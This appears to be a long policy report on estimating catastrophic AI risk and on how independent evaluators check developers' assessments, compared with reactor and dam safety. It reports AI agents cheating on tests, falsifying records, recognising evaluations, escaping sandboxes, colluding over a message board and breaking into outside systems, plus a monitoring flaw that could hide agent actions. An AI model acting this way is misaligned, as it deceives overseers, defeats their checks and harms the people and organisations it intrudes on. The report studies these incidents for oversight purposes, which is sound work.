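A second assessment can cost as much as the first, which may be far more than a review. The Reactor Safety Study took some 60 people, and Lewis's review of it took seven. Whether a second assessment is worth the expense depends on the loss it could prevent. Suppose approving a plant based on a flawed assessment would cause an expected loss of $1 billion. The chance that only the operator's assessment is flawed is 9% if the errors are independent and 5% if half of them overlap. A second assessment is then worth up to $90 million in the first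 case and $50 million in the second, minus the cost of false alarms when the outside team is wrong. If the expected loss were $1 million, it would be worth at most $90,000, which might not pay for even a review.

Delay can also do harm, for example by keeping an old and more dangerous plant running while its replacement waits for approval. The dam review took nine months from the agencies' briefings to the final report, though it did not assess any individual dams. A complete second estimate could take much longer, and the design may change in the meantime.

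For some technologies, there may be few outside experts to hire. Fulton said that Sandia had prepared or was preparing safety analyses for several government missions and a growing number of companies, and worked closely with Los Alamos National Laboratory to validate its models. An outside team would probably include people who had worked at one of these laboratories or learned from those who did. Even if its members were honest and able, they might share many of Sandia's assumptions.

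The most troubling objection is that people may take less care when they expect others to check their work. If this raised the chance of a flaw in the operator's assessment from 10% to 20%, and the outside team shared half of those flaws, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so the regulator would have paid for a second assessment and be no safer than before. Making the operator legally responsible for its own assessment, whatever the outside team concludes, should reduce this effect, though everyone in the Nimrod case seems to have had a formal responsibility.

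A second estimate also lets officials pick the number they prefer. The regulator can limit this by deciding in advance how to handle a disagreement, for instance by using the higher figure until the teams explain the difference.

A partial reassessment avoids some of these costs. An outside team could draw up its own list of accident scenarios, rerun the computer code, and re-estimate the few inputs that most affect the result. Even one such check can be worthwhile, as Lewis's group showed by recalculating the strontium in a river. For most hazardous plants, a peer review and a partial reassessment are probably a better use of money than a complete second assessment. The exceptions are new designs and cases where the estimated risk is close to the limit and the possible harm is very large.

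### Conditions for an independent check

The experience of these industries suggests five conditions, which apply to reviewers as well as to teams making their own estimates.

- Someone other than the assessed party should choose and pay the assessors. Where operators have to bear the cost, they can pay a fee to the regulator, which then does the hiring.
- The assessors need access to the model, the data and the staff, not only the finished report. Banks run into this problem with models they buy, because the seller may keep the code secret.
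- They should be free to publish their findings, including any disagreements among themselves. The assessed party can correct factual mistakes first, and the assessors can leave out military or commercial secrets.
- The assessed party should have to answer each main finding in writing, by changing the assessment or explaining why not.
- Someone should be able to delay the decision until that answer arrives. Congress did this by withholding money for the Kansas laboratory. The delay needs a time limit, or the assessors could block a project simply by asking for more work.

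None of the working arrangements fully meets them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the critics | Do they make their own estimate? | What happens to their findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review under the 2004 bulletin | The agency under review | Not required | For the most influential assessments, the agency publishes a written response |
| Space nuclear board under the 2019 memorandum | Federal agencies, with terms and cost agreed by the sponsor and NASA | No | The official who decides on the launch must consider them |
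| Challenge of bank models | The bank | Sometimes, by comparison with other models | The challengers should have enough standing to get changes made, but the guidance isn't binding |
| Dam-safety review of 2020 | The Army Corps, one of the agencies under review | No | Published, with no duty to respond in the law's quoted passage |

The conditions can partly substitute for one another. Most physicists who could judge a collider's safety have ties to the laboratories, so a better way of choosing reviewers would have a limited effect. Publication matters more in such a field because it lets people outside the panel check the argument, as Kent did with the Brookhaven review.

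## How are catastrophic risks from advanced AI estimated today?

Developers of advanced AI seldom publish a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk, although reviewers of reactors, dams and high-containment laboratories usually have one to examine. No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, so developers judge the risk from tests, written arguments and experience with earlier models. One worry is that an AI model will help somebody make a biological weapon. Another is *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and might, for instance, sabotage the work of people who rely on it.

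The methods answer different questions, and only some of the answers are probabilities.

| Method | What it produces | Does it give a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A judgement that a model can or can't do something dangerous | No |
| Safety case | An argument that the risk is acceptable | Usually only in words, for each step |
| Qualitative rating | A word such as "low" | Only in words, for the catastrophe as a whole |
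| Expert forecast | A percentage | Yes, of a catastrophe by some date |
| PRA adapted to AI | A range of likelihoods for each scenario | Yes, of the scenarios on the list |
| Insurers' pricing of scenarios | A spread of possible losses | Yes, of losses from events that somebody has imagined |

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document published with the models to describe their testing, defines both. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if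 it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes considerable judgement. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and scored its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for the insight of a world-leading expert. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. Anthropic also doubts one of its automated tests, because the grading may reject workable designs and accept unworkable ones. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2. It could not say with full confidence whether the model reaches CB-1, so it applies the safeguards as if it does. This is sensible when wrongly omitting safeguards would do much more harm than applying them unnecessarily.

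But even a certain answer would not give the probability of an attack. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The total chance is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. If a model triples every group's chance, the total rises to 3 in 1,000, but if safeguards block the model's help nine times in ten, it rises to only 1.2 in 1,000. The threshold covers only how much the model raises each group's chance, not how many groups try or how often the safeguards hold.

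One sign that a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research would be a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of the company's progress. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but one with fairly similar abilities, and thezvi argued that Anthropic could no longer be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. He seems right, since the range includes 2. If a reactor owner submitted a result this close to a guideline, NRC staff would expect extra precautions and would probably audit the model used to calculate it.

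### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

Evaluators use the measure directly when they judge risk. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It regarded the model as a low-risk, incremental step towards AI that automates AI research and AI that copies itself and operates out of control. The reasoning is that a model that usually fails at a day's work can't run a research programme by itself.

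In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
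| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper end of the interval in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Running the tests again might narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't show which rule to use.

Whether cheating should count as failure depends on the danger being assessed. If the question is whether GPT-5.6 Sol could do months of useful research unaided, it should, because a faked result is useless to a laboratory. If the question is whether the model could get around security controls, some of the cheating demonstrates that ability. A single time horizon therefore can't measure both abilities, and neither measurement is the probability of a catastrophe.

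METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This evidence is reasonable, but the trend is a poor way to predict whether the next model will depart from it.

The cheating also reassured METR a little, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in tests therefore can't lower the estimated risk much by itself. METR thinks that checking whether models are evading detection requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

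### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties by measuring what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the whole sequence, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

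So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

The uncertainty grows when an attacker has to complete several tasks. If a project required three tasks, and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by the same factor, the whole project would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. At the ends of the interval, it would be 0.4 or 18 times as likely. The low completion rate in the AI group does not suggest an eighteenfold effect, but it is too little evidence to rule out a doubling.

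The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and such trials take months to run and analyse. Evidence about newer models comes mostly from written exercises. In one, Anthropic had biologists and AI specialists use Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. This suggests models now help substantially with planning, but participants were judging their own performance, and the exercise involved no laboratory work. A regulator must either apply an old trial's results to new models or infer laboratory success from written plans, and either choice could change the estimated risk severalfold.

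### The evidence behind "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for its reasons, but that report covers the company's models as of 15 July, before Opus 5.5 came out. The rating therefore depends on the report's argument still applying to Opus 5.5.

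That argument is a form of safety case. Anthropic had already made one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026) reviewed a later version, for Claude Opus 4.6, and described the method. Anthropic lists the pathways by which a model could do serious harm, judges how strong the obstacles to each one are, and adds general claims that make all of them less likely.

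In the August report, which makes eight claims, Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to act against their overseers without being caught. It also judges that the misalignment it already knows about carries low expected harm. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has an unknown, severe misalignment that affects nearly everything the model does, and "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's precautions would prevent catastrophic harm if such a misalignment exists.

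Readers can reasonably assign very different probabilities to these words. One might take "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70%, which gives a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and the precautions fail. Another might choose 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5%. These results differ by a factor of 15 even if both readers accept the same evidence.

Four types of evidence support "very unlikely": experience with earlier Claude models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of the finished models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger word if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But if models recognise tests and behave better in them, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones could mislead, just as two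 pumps can fail together if they share a power supply. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The rating had been "very low" until that summer. In April Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered harmless at that model's level of ability but unacceptable for more capable models. On 24 July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still based its argument on the "very low" rating of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.

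Six days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic had searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The search found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

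Raising the rating was the right response to what a reactor regulator would treat as near misses. But readers can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. A near-miss score like the NRC's would also depend on a disputed model, but others could repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

The August report also revealed a gap in another assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the missing filters went unnoticed for eleven months, and Anthropic lowered a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Somebody had to check that the filters were on, much as inspectors had to find the leaking room in Kansas. A better argument about the filters' reliability would not have exposed the problem.

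The ratings leave out some risks. In February Anthropic said it was focusing on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks. The August report rates four dangers, and offensive hacking is not one of them, although incidents in hacking tests raised the misalignment rating.

### A test that the model may recognise

In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and kept the "low" rating. One piece of evidence looked very encouraging. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software. Most tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for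 Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the 5.2 models' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. Suppose a model recognised nine in ten of these scenarios as tests and never escaped in those, but escaped in 31% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 0.1 × 31%, or 3.1%, which matches the published figure, but its rate in real use could be 31%.

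Some evidence counts against this explanation. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and escaped almost as rarely, in 3.3% of scenarios. This suggests better training explains at least part of the low escape rate, although a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict, and it also draws on monitoring, outside tests and research into the models' internal workings. These other sources matter more as the sandbox results improve.

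### Putting numbers on it

Expert forecasts are the most direct source of estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on short-range questions, gave 0.38%. Both figures are judgments that people reached by weighing arguments, and they differ by a factor of eight. Organisers can score forecasters on questions that resolve within a year or two, as Cooke did with his seed questions, but skill at those questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

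In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead try to build the risk estimate from its parts, using a method derived from the probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors. Assessors first systematically examine the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it might affect. This gives them a broader list of hazards than the few that are already widely discussed. They then trace each hazard forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system, as in event trees and fault trees.

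Next, the assessors divide each scenario into steps and use reference examples to place its likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as factors of ten. They accept both test results and theoretical arguments as evidence, and write down every important assumption. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

A hypothetical case illustrates the effect of the bands: an AI agent with access to a power company's computers causes a disaster only if it escapes its controls, reaches the equipment and defeats the backups.

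| Step | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes its controls in a given year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Reaches the equipment, if it escapes | 1 in 10 | Almost certain |
| Defeats the backups, if it reaches the equipment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| All three | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

The resulting probability covers only one scenario and spans a thousandfold range. The table is still useful because it shows what to investigate. If engineers could show that the backups fail at most once in 1,000 attempts, the upper figure would fall to 1 in 10,000. Adding up the scenarios is more doubtful, because the total covers only those the assessors thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for the rest, but its size is a guess.

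Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, concentrate on the missing scenarios. They point out that drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and only have to estimate how often a drug will cause it, whereas many AI disasters are ones that nobody has described. They propose a cycle with three steps:

- One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including causes and what might limit the damage.
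- Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost.
- Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle begins again.

In the simplest version of their mathematics, the total loss by time *t* is

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

where N(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to then and each Z is the loss from one of them. If underwriters expected an event once in 1,000 years and an average loss of $200 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million a year. The formula also gives the chance of much worse years, which is what a regulator would want to see. But nobody can use it without first knowing roughly what a loss would look like, hence the stories.

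The precedent is American terrorism insurance. For 2024, the federal programme asked large insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The exercise shows that insurers can price a disaster that has never happened, but it shows less about probability, because they were told to assume that the bomb had gone off. An explosion on one particular corner is also far less likely than an explosion somewhere in Atlanta, so underwriters have to decide how many similar events each scenario represents. Otherwise, adding detail to a scenario will make the risk look smaller.

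Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process could also calm exaggerated fears, since a vague threat may look less plausible once somebody has to explain how it would happen. Independent underwriters would help, because the people who write the scenarios may well overrate them. The underwriters' independence would do less to fill gaps in the list of scenarios.

### How far the comparison with reactors goes

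Reactors and AI systems both depend on layers of protection, and both can suffer linked failures and human mistakes. Near misses are informative for both. AI systems are easier to test repeatedly than reactor parts such as pumps, because developers can run a test thousands of times in a day. By the rule of three, three million independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is at most about one in a million per trial.

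The limit applies only to that model under those conditions. Anthropic released new flagship models in July, September and November 2026, so a clean record for one may be weak evidence about its successor. Rates per use can also mislead. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around controls, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A rate just below that would mean almost 100 cases per million responses. None of the cases Anthropic found showed the model pursuing a goal of its own, which matters more than the count.

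Analyzing risk component by component works poorly for advanced AI. An engineer can multiply the failure rates of pumps and valves, but Wisakanto and colleagues note that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. They add that a model may develop ways to fail that nobody had mapped, and compare this to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

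Unlike earthquakes, people who attack an AI system also look for its weakest safeguard. An attacker who finds one way past a filter can reuse it and tell others, so past failure rates understate future ones. A model, unlike a pump, might also perform more reliably because it is being tested.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect, often privately owned and developing unpredictably. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be valuable, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For risk assessment, the lesson is probably to trace possible accidents step by step, as nuclear analysts do, but to be much more sceptical of the total risk estimate than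 they are.

### Would a number be false precision?

Numbers would make AI risk assessments easier to criticise. A regulator can't compare "low" with a numerical limit, and two developers may use the word for risks that differ a hundredfold. Reviewers also can't judge how much a possible flaw in the argument for a "low" rating matters unless they know how low the claimed risk is. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current methods often leave important assumptions undocumented. Requiring a number wouldn't ensure that developers document them, but anyone calculating one must at least choose inputs that others can question.

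The case against numerical estimates is that most of the inputs would be guesses. Carpenter and colleagues themselves warn that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. Even with pump and valve records, the Reactor Safety Study gave an error range that was far too narrow. Readers also remember the headline figure and forget the caveats, as they did with the study's comparison between reactors and meteorites. A developer that wants to release a model could set each doubtful input a little too low and produce a figure that looks more scientific than a rating of "low" but is no better founded.

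These objections are strong against a single figure for the total risk, but weaker against numbers for the parts that developers can measure, such as how often filters miss a dangerous request, and a wide range for the rest. Anthropic could begin by stating the range of yearly probabilities it means by "low". If that range were 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, it might look embarrassingly vague, but regulators would learn that its upper end was a hundred times the NRC's guideline for reactor core damage, and they could ask what evidence would bring it down.

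## Who checks AI developers' risk assessments, and how independent are the checks?

The owner of an American reactor has to satisfy NRC staff before starting it up, but no American regulator had to accept Anthropic's "low" risk rating before the company released Claude Opus 5.5. The same is true of other American developers. Outsiders examine developers' claims about risk mostly at the developers' invitation. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The best-documented check followed an accident at OpenAI in July 2026.

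### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI ran a hacking test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages, and several hundred went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated and wrote a technical report. It also let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety. OpenAI's report and the outsiders' report came out in the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

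The outsiders' report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. The three investigators agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions, including how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the test's design contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the questions that a regulator deciding whether to let similar tests resume would most want answered: whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good.

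The three took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six after OpenAI invited them back twice. They questioned nine researchers and received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, but the three could state whether anything important was missing. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

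Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers, so securing the answers better would not have removed the motive. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified as experiments. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Reactor inspectors also have to deal with unreliable records, but AI agents can falsify the records themselves.

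Their most useful step may have been to question the sample. For the first two visits they relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The three then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100, about 3% could still have been missing, by the rule of three.

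The weakest part of the investigation was the analysis of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the three investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. This is another case where a check and the thing it checks could fail for the same reason. Using another developer's model would have reduced the overlap, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a rival.

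METR had already listed what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. The three were given interviews and transcripts, but they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that model was unavailable to its own researchers too. Their investigation also did not cover training.

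The result was closer to a separate assessment than to a peer review, because the outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. But OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. One commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. That is a fair standard for an accident of this size, but a company is unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

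### A look at the monitoring system

During some of the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the arrangement, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI computers that stayed in the building.

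They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. This matters because a safety case like Anthropic's depends partly on monitoring. Someone who read only a description of the system would probably have missed this flaw.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators had agreed not to disclose redactions on their own. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the fixes. Publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. That reason for secrecy weakens once the flaw is fixed, and it does not justify concealing that something was redacted.

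### Employee-like access, and something less

In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team this access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

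OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table combines descriptions from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months inside OpenAI, which can withhold information and chooses the staff it meets |
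| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | "Deep access", otherwise undefined |

OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its researchers have, including source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can often approve each member of the assessors' teams and has the final say on much of what they see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four assessors credible and is glad that OpenAI made the agreements voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of what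 Altman pledged.

Some limits on outside assessors' access are easier to defend than others. A developer has good reason to keep its secrets off an evaluator's computers. METR (2026) reported in August that outsiders had tried to get into its systems and that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having assessors work under supervision on company machines deals with that problem. Letting the company decide which employees an assessor may question does little for security, and it makes it easier for the company to keep assessors away from the employees who are most worried.

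### What the White House accord adds

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

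Under the accord, the outside evaluator assesses whether controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrow form of verification, since a filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would pass if it stopped half of them. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. This is a good question, although she has an interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments.

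### What the law requires

In July, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the only one of the three to require a yearly independent audit. The audit requirement applies to developers of the most advanced models if they had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies.

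According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the developer hires the auditor, who must be independent and experienced and must get all the necessary materials. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, adds that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive them. Carahsoft lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

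The audit tests whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The law requires the framework to address subjects including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the developer writes the framework, so the less a company promises, the easier the audit is to pass. The NRC's reviewers, by contrast, compare a reactor's PRA with a standard that the reactor's owner didn't write.

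Two state laws, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, require disclosure and let the state attorney general seek penalties, but neither requires an audit. In California, SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors. In Congress, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license private verifiers, whom developers would hire. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

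California has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and what the attorney general calls 80 examples of a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. A lawsuit comes after the events in question, but it lets the state demand documents that an invited evaluator could only request.

The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that the Act's code of practice does require independent assessment in some cases, but developers choose whether to sign the code. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives the European Commission powers that no American agency has. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it, demand access to the model,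 and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it if it is dangerous. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who pays, and who talks

METR takes no fees from AI companies or their employees, but it gets early access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products, such as $400,000 of credits at OpenAI. It has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship". An evaluator funded by donations can keep operating without such credits, but it can't examine an unreleased model if the developer withdraws access.

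Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses while its evaluators work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it. A firm as large as Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic, but a damaging report could still cost it sales.

Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with only one company would rotate after a set period. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending would have come to between $10 million and $50 million per company in 2025. The fund would remove the most direct financial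 pressure on assessors at a modest price, but it would still need a way to get them access to the companies.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face review. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable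 to get it removed.

OpenAI rejected their account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't give a more specific reason for the firings.

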